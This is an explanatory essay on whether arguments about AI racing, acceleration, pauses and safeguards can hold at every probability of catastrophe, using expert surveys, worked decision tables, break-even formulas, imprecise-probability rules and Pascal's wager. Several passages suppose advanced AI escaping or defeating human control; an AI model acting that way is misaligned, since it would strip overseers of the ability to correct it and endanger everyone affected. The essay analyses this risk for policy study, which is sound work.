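# When AI strategy arguments that claim to hold at every probability of catastrophe are sound

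## Why people look for AI arguments that do not depend on the probability of catastrophe

P(doom) is the probability that a person assigns to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The term began on internet forums about AI risk and spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Most arguments about how fast to build AI depend in part on this probability, so someone who puts it at 90% will usually want different policies from someone who puts it at 0.1%.

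Some arguments about AI strategy are meant to hold whatever the probability of catastrophe is. People make them for racing to build AI before a rival does, for speeding AI up, for pausing it, and for policies that supposedly do good in every future. Their appeal is largely practical, because informed people's estimates of that probability differ by a factor of hundreds or more, and nobody has found a way to resolve the disagreement.

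### How far apart the estimates are

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his p(doom) below 0.01%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a figure of more than 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses that figure as a number without data behind it. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number that week but spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

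Surveys are a better guide than quotations. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Globaia's *How It Could Go* reports that when AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with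 1,580 researchers, the median doubled to 10%. The question sets no date, so that 10% covers all future time.

People who work on the risk give higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Most of them had presumably chosen the field because they already thought the danger serious, so the figure is weak evidence of what experts at large believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% bin among the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Self-selection probably had an even stronger effect on that group.

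The most recent expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, where "rapid" means that by 2030 AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. This probability differs from p(doom) because humanity could lose a tenth of its people and recover, or lose control of its future without mass death.

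Some of the spread comes from asking different people different questions, but much of it remains when everyone answers the same one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.1%. The 22 participants spent eight weeks reading and arguing with each other. By the end they could summarise the other side's case well, but the median estimates had moved only to 20% and 0.12%. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers might narrow the gap, but one of the most informative would close only about a twentieth of it on average. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the skeptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

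Asking language models has not helped either. Kauk asked 241 of them the AI Impacts question, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Kauk thinks this apparent convergence probably reflects the models' training data, which includes the published surveys.

### Who wants an argument without a number

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to stop companies from building ever more powerful AI, has a web page listing well-known people's estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. The page ends by telling readers, "However high your p(doom) is, you probably agree" that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future. This is a sensible way for a campaign to build a coalition, because a supporter at 2% and a supporter at 80% can sign the same petition without first agreeing on a forecast.

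Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this figure in its case for halting the race. A company whose chief executive holds that view needs a reason to build AI despite the risk, preferably one that staff, investors and regulators with different estimates can also accept. The argument that a less careful developer will otherwise build it first looks like such a reason, because it seems to hold whether the danger is large or small.

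Governments have to act before the experts agree. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though experts had not settled on a p(doom). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, point out that defence planners prepare for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing how likely it is. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends policies that stay useful across a range of AI futures. But preparation is the easy case, because a ministry can plan for a fast future and a slow one at the same time, whereas it has to choose between speeding up a training run and halting it.

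The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* makes the general claim, and its author would fund much the same safety projects at any probability of catastrophe between 1% and 99%. A commenter who works on prioritisation replied that whether an action helps or harms can depend on the probability. For example, whether to race for highly capable AI depends on how the danger of an accident compares with the danger of somebody else misusing the technology. Someone defending the post in the same thread argued that what matters is how much a project can lower p(doom), and that a cut from 10% to 1% and a cut from 99% to 90% each make the future ten times as valuable.

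The arithmetic is wrong for the first of those cuts, which raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, a gain of a tenth. The second, which lowers the risk from 99% to 90%, does multiply the chance of survival by ten. Each project adds nine percentage points of survival, so a person who cares about the total gain should value them equally. With that correction, the defence works for projects that everyone agrees will lower the risk, but the commenter's example was racing, and people disagree about whether racing lowers it.

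Another option is to stop asking for a probability of catastrophe. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recalls a dispute about the value of free speech that made no progress until the two sides discussed concrete mechanisms for social media, when they quickly agreed. The commenter expects the same to happen with AI because they believe robustly good policies exist. Such policies may exist, but someone would still have to show that a given policy is one of them.

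### A small decision table

In decision theory, an *option* is one of the courses of action a person is comparing. A *state* is a way the world might be, as far as the person knows. Each option leads to an *outcome* in each state, and the person gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The numbers below are made up, on a scale where 0 is extinction and 100 is the best available future.

| Option | State A: today's methods can control advanced AI | State B: today's methods cannot control it |
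|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Delay ten years | 90 | 45 |

In state A, a delay lowers the value of the outcome by ten points, because cures and wealth arrive late. In state B, building now ends in disaster, while a delay gives even odds of finding a method of control in time. The expected value of a delay in state B is therefore 45 points, half of the 90 that a delayed success is worth.

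The *expected value* of an option is the average of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability of its state. Write *p* for the probability of state B. Then:

- Build now: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- Delay ten years: 90 × (1 − *p*) + 45 × *p*

If *p* is 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, building now scores higher than delay, 90 to 85.5. If *p* is 25%, the median among the summit attendees, delay scores higher, 78.75 to 75. Two people can therefore agree on every entry in the table and on the rule for combining them, yet recommend opposite policies because they disagree about *p*.

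Survey figures fit the table only loosely. In the table, *p* is the probability that the world is in state B. In this example, building now brings disaster in state B and only there, so *p* equals p(doom) conditional on building now. Delay prevents half of those disasters, so p(doom) conditional on delay is half as large. The AI Impacts and summit questions do not specify a policy, so each answer is an average of such conditional probabilities, weighted by what the respondent expects humanity to do. Sarma and colleagues make a practical version of this complaint when they argue that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability.

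People can also dispute the entries. Someone who thinks a delay would give a reckless rival the lead will write a number lower than 45, and someone who is seriously ill and hoping for a cure may write one lower than 90.

### Deep uncertainty

The table works well for a coin toss because everybody agrees on the two states, their probabilities of one half each, and what each outcome pays. Anyone who doubts that the coin is fair can toss it a thousand times and count the heads.

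Robert Lempert of RAND and colleagues use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities to put into it, or the value to place on the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and AI strategy has all three. FAS describes the disagreement about the model. One camp sees current AI as overhyped, another sees a powerful but manageable technology comparable to electricity, and a third sees an early form of systems that could escape human control. The surveys show the disagreement about probabilities. People also disagree about values. One respondent at the February summit put the probability of extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent human disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another person could accept both forecasts and consider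 the same future a catastrophe.

Lohn uses a die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the chance could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen faces has a star, or as high as 4/6, if they all do. If you had seen all six faces, the three figures would be the same. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk, and that a single p(doom) doesn't show how much of it there is. Someone who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, or may have almost no evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe.

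*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI the way one can list the faces of a die, so any decision table would leave some of them out. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* contrasts a p(doom) of 15% with the probability that a bridge collapses. Engineers can check the bridge figure against load calculations and the record of other bridges, but no such record exists for the end of humanity.

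An individual can still estimate the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), and act on that estimate. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, would say that anyone forced to choose between building and delaying AI reveals something about their p(doom). The difficulty is for groups that must decide together but can't agree on a probability to use. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that analysis built on predictions can then undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Some writers respond by declining to quantify the probabilities at all, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Others test strategies against many simulated futures, as in RAND's Robust Decision Making.

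### What acceleration and pause mean

*Acceleration* means acting to make advanced AI arrive sooner, for instance by removing regulation or building more computing capacity. Its supporters stress the harm of waiting, above all to people alive today who would miss the medical progress that AI might bring. Leaving development at its present speed is a separate option, although people often argue for the two together.

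A *pause* is a deliberate, usually temporary, halt or delay in developing or deploying the most capable AI. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes moratoriums that end quickly, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that harden into law, and judges an indefinite AI pause to be substantially worse than a brief one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for all relevant companies and governments to coordinate to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which goes further than a brief pause by a few companies. Support for "a pause" can therefore cover different policies. In a survey that Sandle (2026) described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned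 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A decision table would need separate rows for slowing and stopping, with different numbers in each.

In the made-up example above, the better option changes somewhere between a 10% and a 25% probability of catastrophe, so your p(doom) matters. Yet people on several sides of this debate say that it doesn't. What must be true of the options, the states and the outcomes for that claim to be correct?

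## What it means for one option to be better at every probability

When someone says that a policy is right whatever your p(doom), they could mean at least four things. From strongest to weakest:

1. The policy does at least as well as the alternative in every state, and better in at least one. Decision theorists call this *dominance*.
2. The policy has the higher expected value at every probability in a stated range, such as 10% to 50%.
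3. The policy has the higher expected value once the probability of danger passes a certain point, the *break-even probability*.
4. The policy gives acceptable results over most of a stated range of probabilities.

Only dominance lets the listener ignore probabilities. To assess the other three claims, the listener needs at least a rough range of probabilities. Because people use the same everyday phrase for all four, it is easy to argue for a weaker claim and then conclude dominance.

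A common dominance claim in debates about AI is that each developer does better by racing, whether or not its rivals race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this claim.

Most of what follows uses one example, in which a developer can add a safeguard, such as six months of extra testing, before releasing a system. The numbers are illustrative and on the same 0-to-100 scale as before.

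| Option | State A: the AI is safe | State B: the AI is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 | 0 |
| Safeguard | 98 | 20 |

The safeguard lowers the payoff in state A from 100 to 98, because it slightly delays the benefits of AI. In state B, it gives roughly one chance in five of catching the problem in time. It does not dominate, since 98 is less than 100. A safeguard that caused no delay, with payoffs of 100 and 20, would dominate. People could accept this without agreeing on how bad or how likely extinction is, because it requires only that 100 is no worse than 100 and 20 is better than 0.

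### Why "at every probability" amounts to dominance

A short proof shows that if one option does worse than another in some state, it also has the lower expected value at some probabilities.

Take any finite number of states, *n*. Option A pays *a*₁ in state 1, *a*₂ in state 2 and so on, and option B pays *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. Write *d*₁ for the difference *a*₁ − *b*₁, and likewise for the other states. If the states have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and these are the same whichever option one chooses, then

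expected value of A − expected value of B = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*d*ₙ

Option A has at least as high an expected value as option B under every possible set of probabilities exactly when A does at least as well as B in every state.

If A does at least as well in every state, none of the differences is negative. The sum is a weighted average of those differences, so it cannot be negative either.

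Now suppose that A has at least B's expected value under every set of probabilities. One of those sets gives state 1 a probability of 100% and every other state 0%. The sum then reduces to *d*₁, so *d*₁ cannot be negative. The same step works for each of the other states, which completes the proof.

If A also does strictly better in some state, A has a higher expected value for anyone who gives that state a probability above zero.

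The second half of the proof uses people who are completely certain, but near-certainty is enough, so the proof still works if nobody should be certain about AI. If A does worse than B in one state, B still comes out ahead for someone who puts *almost* all of their probability on that state. In the safeguard example, a person who gives state B a probability of 1% should still reject the safeguard. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to argue that no reasonable person could hold a probability that low, which is an argument about probabilities.

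A quick way to test the claim that a policy has the higher expected value at every p(doom) is to look for one state in which the policy does worse. Most protective measures fail this test because they do worse than no protection when the danger turns out not to exist.

The result takes four things as given:

- Everyone accepts the payoffs, or at least accepts which option does better in each state.
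- The table includes every state that matters, since a single extra state in which the safeguard backfires would end a claim of dominance.
- The comparison covers only the options in the table, and a third option might beat both.
- The choice does not change the probabilities of the states, a condition known as act-independence.

Troffaes (2018) states the last condition as a simplifying assumption in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, but people who argue about AI strategy often leave it unstated.

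### Stochastic dominance

A weaker relation with a similar name is *first-order stochastic dominance*. One option first-order stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each payoff level and more likely to reach at least one.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates the difference with two tickets on a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket stochastically dominates, because both tickets give a 50% chance of at least $1 and only the Tails ticket gives any chance of $2. It does not dominate state by state, because the Heads ticket pays more when the coin lands heads.

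Hardly anyone thinks it rational to choose a stochastically dominated option. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice in philosophy or economics that allows it. One argument against choosing such an option is that if only the payoffs and their probabilities matter, you can rearrange which equally likely state brings which payoff without changing anything that matters. Moving the $2 prize from tails to heads, for example, makes the richer ticket better state by state.

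That rearrangement works only because the two sides of the coin are equally likely. If tails has a probability of 40%, the Heads ticket gives a 60% chance of at least $1 and the Tails ticket only a 40% chance, so the Tails ticket no longer stochastically dominates. It still has the higher expected value (80 cents against 60). Unlike state-by-state dominance, stochastic dominance can appear or vanish as the probabilities change, so anyone who appeals to it still has to argue about p(doom).

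Stochastic dominance doesn't help with the safeguard either. At any *p* strictly between 0% and 100%, the developer has a chance of reaching 100 only without the safeguard and is sure of at least 20 only with it, so neither option stochastically dominates the other.

Tarsney's main result is that an option with higher expected value can stochastically dominate its rival once we include enough uncertainty about how much value the world contains regardless of our choice. This may narrow disputes between people who agree on the odds but differ in how much risk they will accept. But Tarsney assumes precise probabilities throughout, so the result doesn't narrow disputes about the odds themselves.

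### The break-even probability

Let *p* again be the probability of state B. Without the safeguard, the expected value is 100 × (1 − *p*). With it, the expected value is 98 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p*. Subtracting the first from the second gives 22*p* − 2, which is zero when *p* is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The safeguard is better above that probability and worse below it.

| *p* | No safeguard | Safeguard |
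|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| 5% | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| 9.1% | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| 25% | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 23.9 |

With two states, the difference in expected value between two options is a straight line in *p*. A straight line that is above zero at both ends of a range is above zero everywhere in between, so checking the ends is enough. The safeguard is better at 10% and at 25%, and therefore at every probability between them. It is not better at 5%, so the claim fails for the range from 5% to 25%.

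Medical researchers developed the same calculation for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease, although doctors have not used it widely in practice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic formula, which is due to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer:

break-even probability = 1 / (1 + benefit / harm)

Here the benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who doesn't. The safeguard gains 20 points in state B and loses 2 in state A, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10), or 1/11 again. In the earlier choice between building now and delaying ten years, delay gained 45 points in one state and lost 10 in the other, so the break-even probability is about 18%.

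Since only the ratio of benefit to harm matters, we can calculate the ratio that would persuade a sceptic from their probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 0.12%, the final median of the sceptics in the eight-week study described earlier, should accept a safeguard only if its benefit in the bad state is more than about 830 times its harm in the good one. At 0.01%, the ratio has to exceed 9,999. Some precautions that do little harm might qualify, but these ratios are hard to reach for anything that noticeably delays or restricts AI.

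A break-even of 9.1% falls in the middle of the disagreement. The median AI Impacts respondent gave 5% in 2023, below the break-even, and 10% a year later, just above it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25%, all above 9.1%. It also describes research that found AI experts polarised into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. When the break-even lies between two such camps, members of each can honestly say that the exact number doesn't matter, because everyone they usually talk to is on the same side of the break-even.

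A comparison of more than two options can have more than one break-even probability. Troffaes compares six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. The bet with the highest expected value changes when the chance of heads is 40% and again when it is two-thirds.

A different problem arises when there are more than two states. Suppose state B is split into an accident, against which the safeguard gains 20 points, and deliberate misuse, against which it gains nothing. Two people can then share a p(doom) of 12%, conditional on not using the safeguard, and still disagree about whether to use it. The safeguard is better by 0.64 points if all of the danger comes from accidents, but worse by 1.76 points if all of it comes from misuse. Checking the two ends of the range is therefore no longer enough. If upper and lower limits on the probabilities define the range,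 one has to check every corner of it.

The formula also requires the probability of a *state*, while p(doom) is the probability of an *outcome*. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot when a scan shows a new clot, but a new clot is also what blood thinners are supposed to prevent. An analyst who treats it as both the disease and the bad result counts it twice. The researchers suggest taking it as certain that the patient has an underlying tendency to clot, and treating when the risk of a clot without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of clots it prevents. By analogy, a safeguard that always loses 2% of the value of a good future and prevents a fifth of catastrophes is worth having when p(doom), conditional on not using it, is above 2% / 20%, or 10%. This is a little higher than 9.1% because the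 safeguard causes the same loss in both states.

### Rules for a set of probabilities

A group that can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of such a set of probabilities as a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. The committee can also represent one person torn between several views.

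Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, start from a test that the main decision rules share. The test rejects an option if another available option has a higher expected value at every probability in the set. In the committee picture, this means that if every member prefers A to B, the committee doesn't choose B. A committee whose opinions run from 10% to 25% must therefore choose the safeguard over no safeguard.

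When the members disagree, the committee needs a further rule. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists the same three main candidates that Schervish and colleagues compare:

- *Maximality* permits any option unless some single alternative beats it for every probability in the set.
- *E-admissibility* permits an option only if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set.
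- *Maximin expected value* finds each option's lowest expected value over the set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

Schervish and colleagues show how these rules come apart with three options and a probability of state 1 anywhere from 25% to 75%.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on state 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Maximality permits all three options, because none beats another at every probability in the range. E-admissibility excludes the compromise, because at any probability one of the bets is worth at least 0.5. Maximin expected value permits only the compromise, because each bet could be worth as little as 0.25.

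At every probability, some option is better than the compromise, but no single option is better than it at every probability. An opponent of a middle course on AI could prove the first statement and seem to have proved the second. The two statements become equivalent if people can choose between options at random, though governments do not usually set AI policy that way. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the bets has an expected value of 0.5 in both states, so it dominates the compromise. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) gives the general theorem, due to Abraham Wald and David Pearce: an option is not best under any probabilities exactly when some random mixture of options does strictly better in every state.

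The philosopher Isaac Levi, who devised E-admissibility, thinks a rational person should never choose the compromise here. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) objects that maximality discards information. In one of his examples, a person can take either of two opposite gambles, each of which wins $55 or loses $45, or decline both. Declining is never best, because at any probability at least one gamble has a positive expected value. If the gambles instead win $45 or lose $55, declining is best when the probabilities are close to even. E-admissibility permits declining only in the second case, whereas maximality permits all three options in both.

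Peter Walley, the statistician whose version of maximality Levi criticises, replies that the two rules agree when random mixtures of the options are available, which he thinks is reasonable to assume. Levi thinks such mixtures are usually unavailable. He seems right about this for AI policy, but his rule still isn't the obvious choice for a divided committee, because a policy that nobody thinks best may be the only one both sides can accept. Consistency doesn't decide between the rules either, since *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) gives each its own complete set of axioms.

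Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, as Troffaes points out. Suppose the committee is deciding on the safeguard, and its members' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0.12% to 20%, the final medians of the two groups in the eight-week study. Both rules then permit either choice. This accurately reflects the disagreement, but the committee has to find some other way to decide.

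Maximin expected value does recommend the safeguard. The worst case for both options is the top of the range, 20%, where the safeguard is worth 82.4 and no safeguard is worth 80. The skeptics' 0.12% doesn't affect this result, and neither would a lower figure or more skeptics. If the committee is completely ignorant, so that its range runs from 0% to 100%, the rule compares only the worst outcomes, which are 20 with the safeguard and 0 without it. It would then recommend the safeguard even if the safeguard cut the value of a good future from 100 to 21. Someone may have good reasons to be that cautious, but those reasons don't show that the safeguard is better at every probability.

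Levi allows worst-case reasoning only to break ties among E-admissible options. Walley also treats it as one possible tie-breaker, but among maximal options.

The philosopher Adam Elga also raised a well-known objection to using sets of probabilities at all. He imagines someone who knows nothing about a coin and is offered two bets in turn. One pays $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Each bet alone might have an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so refusing it seems permissible. But taking both guarantees a gain of $5, which a person who refuses both gives up. Elga concluded that rational people must have precise probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he has since acknowledged that one kind of rule for sets forbids refusing both bets, and other philosophers defend rules that permit it.

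In a more practical answer to a similar worry of Walley's, Levi says that someone who expects to face both choices should consider them together. This is good advice for AI policy. One measure might gain 15 points if AI is safe and lose 10 if it is not, while another loses 10 if AI is safe and gains 15 if it is not. A divided committee could reject each in turn, even though adopting both would gain five points whether or not AI is safe, and so dominates doing nothing.

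### Acceptable over most of a range

The weakest of the four claims is about whether the policy is acceptable, not whether it is better than a rival. An option can dominate a terrible alternative and still be unacceptable, or be acceptable at nearly every probability without ever being the best choice.

One precise version is the *domain criterion*, which dates from 1963. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) uses it to compare ways of managing a forest. The decision-maker chooses a minimum acceptable result, and an option's score is the share of scenarios in which it reaches that minimum.

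The minimum expected value a developer requires can determine which plan meets it over more of the probability range. If *p* ranges from 0% to 50% and the minimum is 75, the plan without the safeguard meets it up to a *p* of 25%, or half of the range, while the plan with the safeguard meets it up to about 29%, or 59% of the range. If the minimum rises to 95, the plan without the safeguard meets it over 10% of the range and the plan with the safeguard over only about 8%, so the order reverses even though the payoffs and probabilities are the same.

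The width of the range and the scoring method also matter. Scoring an option by the share of the range it covers gives 0% to 10% the same weight as 40% to 50%, which is close to assuming that the two are equally likely. Other measures of robustness give different rankings. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which ranks climate policies by how far each could fall short of the best one available, cautions that a measure based on acceptable results might have ranked them differently.

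## Arguments from a small probability and a very large stake

Some people argue that a catastrophe would be so bad that any probability above zero, or above a low figure such as 1%, justifies acting. For example, in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) starts from at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years and concludes that the world needs caution and research. Some expected-value arguments for a pause have the same form.

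An argument of this kind is in effect a claim that the break-even probability is very low. The six-month safeguard breaks even at 9.1%, but the more good a measure does if the danger is real, the lower its break-even probability. As the benefit grows without limit, the break-even probability approaches zero, so a large enough stake seems to make the probability of catastrophe irrelevant.

### Pascal's wager

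The best-known argument of this form comes from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who wanted to show that believing in God is the best bet, whether or not anyone can prove that God exists. In 1972 the philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished three arguments in Pascal's notes, an analysis Svačinová describes as standard.

The argument from dominance uses no probabilities. If God exists, believers gain everything and unbelievers get misery. If God does not exist, neither group gains or loses anything. Believing therefore does at least as well in both states and better in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* points out that this gives strict atheists no reason to believe, because they put the probability of God's existence at zero. Believers may also give up something, such as worldly pleasures, if God does not exist. Pascal saw this problem and imagined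 an opponent replying, "I may perhaps wager too much." Any such loss ends the dominance, just as a two-point loss ended it for the safeguard.

In the argument from expectation, Pascal accounts for what a believer gives up by treating belief as staking one life on a game with even odds. A prize of two lives would make the bet fair and three would make it good, so an eternity of happiness is more than enough. But the argument works only for people who accept the even odds, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss".

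Most people now use "Pascal's wager" to mean the argument from dominating expectation, which does not require even odds that God exists. Pascal gives salvation infinite value and everything else finite value.

| Option | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | infinite | finite |
| Do not believe | finite | finite |

Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite. Believing in God therefore has infinite expected value, and not believing has finite expected value, whether someone thinks the chance that God exists is one in a billion or is nearly sure that God exists.

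### Many gods

Pascal's table includes only one god. The philosopher Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way, and later critics added gods who punish exactly the people Pascal's God rewards. If one of these gods has any chance of existing, believing in Pascal's God brings both a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so believing no longer has an expected value to compare with that of not believing.

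Suppose an action has a probability *p* of gaining a finite stake *S* and a probability *q* of losing the same stake. Its expected value, before costs, is (*p* − *q*) × *S*. If *S* is a million units, *p* is 1% and *q* is 0.9%, the action is worth 1,000 units. If *q* is 1.1%, it is worth −1,000. A larger stake magnifies both results but gives no evidence about whether *p* is greater than *q*.

Pascal's defenders mostly reply that some gods are more probable than others. One proposal is to compare infinite prizes by their probabilities, and another is to dismiss gods that no religious tradition supports. These replies may succeed, but they require arguing about relative probability, which the infinite stake was supposed to make unnecessary.

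### Mixed strategies

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Suppose you toss a coin and decide to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as believing outright. So does believing only if you win a lottery. Even if you go out for a hamburger instead, there is some chance that you will end up believing, so every option has the same infinite expected value.

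Bradley Monton replies that if your coin lands tails, you are back where you started and have the same reason to toss again, so you are certain to end up believing. But another critic found a sequence of gambles that avoids this result. You roll a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, and believe only if a chosen number comes up. The chance that you ever believe is only one half.

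The objection applies to infinite stakes. With a finite prize, tossing a coin gives you half the chance of winning and about half the expected gain, so the options no longer tie. But the break-even probability is then above zero, so someone has to estimate the size of the prize and how much each option changes the chance of getting it.

### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) makes the argument with enormous but finite stakes. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that computers powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. On those figures, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the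 loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, although this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of it, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, and Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million.

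The conclusion depends on how one values future people. Bostrom assumes that their lives would be worth living, and that a life is not worth less because it comes later or because many other happy people exist. The conclusion still holds if these assumptions are weakened somewhat. But on a *person-affecting* view, which gives weight mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, it also matters how soon the benefits arrive, because people alive today may die before then. Bostrom says that someone with this view must balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age.

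Bostrom's comparison hardly depends on p(doom). On the billion-year assumption, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than one in 100 million, whether the risk starts at 1% or 50%. The comparison does depend on whether the delay lowers or raises the risk. Suppose the delay has a 51% chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by one point. The expected reduction is 0.02 points, which is worth 200,000 years of delay. If the 51% and 49% change places, the delay does expected harm of the same size, so small doubts about the direction of an effect are extremely important when the stake is very large.

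### Whether 1% and 99% call for the same projects

The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* estimates that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each have less than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It concludes that a p(doom) above 1% is enough to make AI the most important of these risks.

The commenter who offered racing as an example would prefer widely trusted estimates of the danger to billions of dollars for reducing it. The comment quotes Holden Karnofsky, who has written about how the difficulty of *alignment*, or getting AI to do what its developers intend, should affect strategy. If there were good arguments that alignment is very hard, Karnofsky would want funders to spread them and push for coordination, but if there were good arguments that it is not, funders could help the most responsible developers move faster.

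Whether racing helps can depend on the level of risk. Suppose, as a made-up example, that racing removes a 3% risk that a rival misuses AI but raises the risk of an accident by half. If the accident risk was 1%, racing raises it to 1.5%, and total risk falls by 2.5 percentage points. If the accident risk was 20%, racing raises it to 30%, and total risk rises by seven points. Racing lowers total risk only if the accident risk was below 6%, a threshold well inside the range from 1% to 99%.

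The post's author answered that any probability above 1% is enough to settle whether different interventions do more good than harm, because in a perfect world a 1% chance of extinction would make companies and governments very cautious. This doesn't address racing, because a government worried about a rival may think racing is the cautious policy. In the calculation, it would be right at 1% but wrong at 20%.

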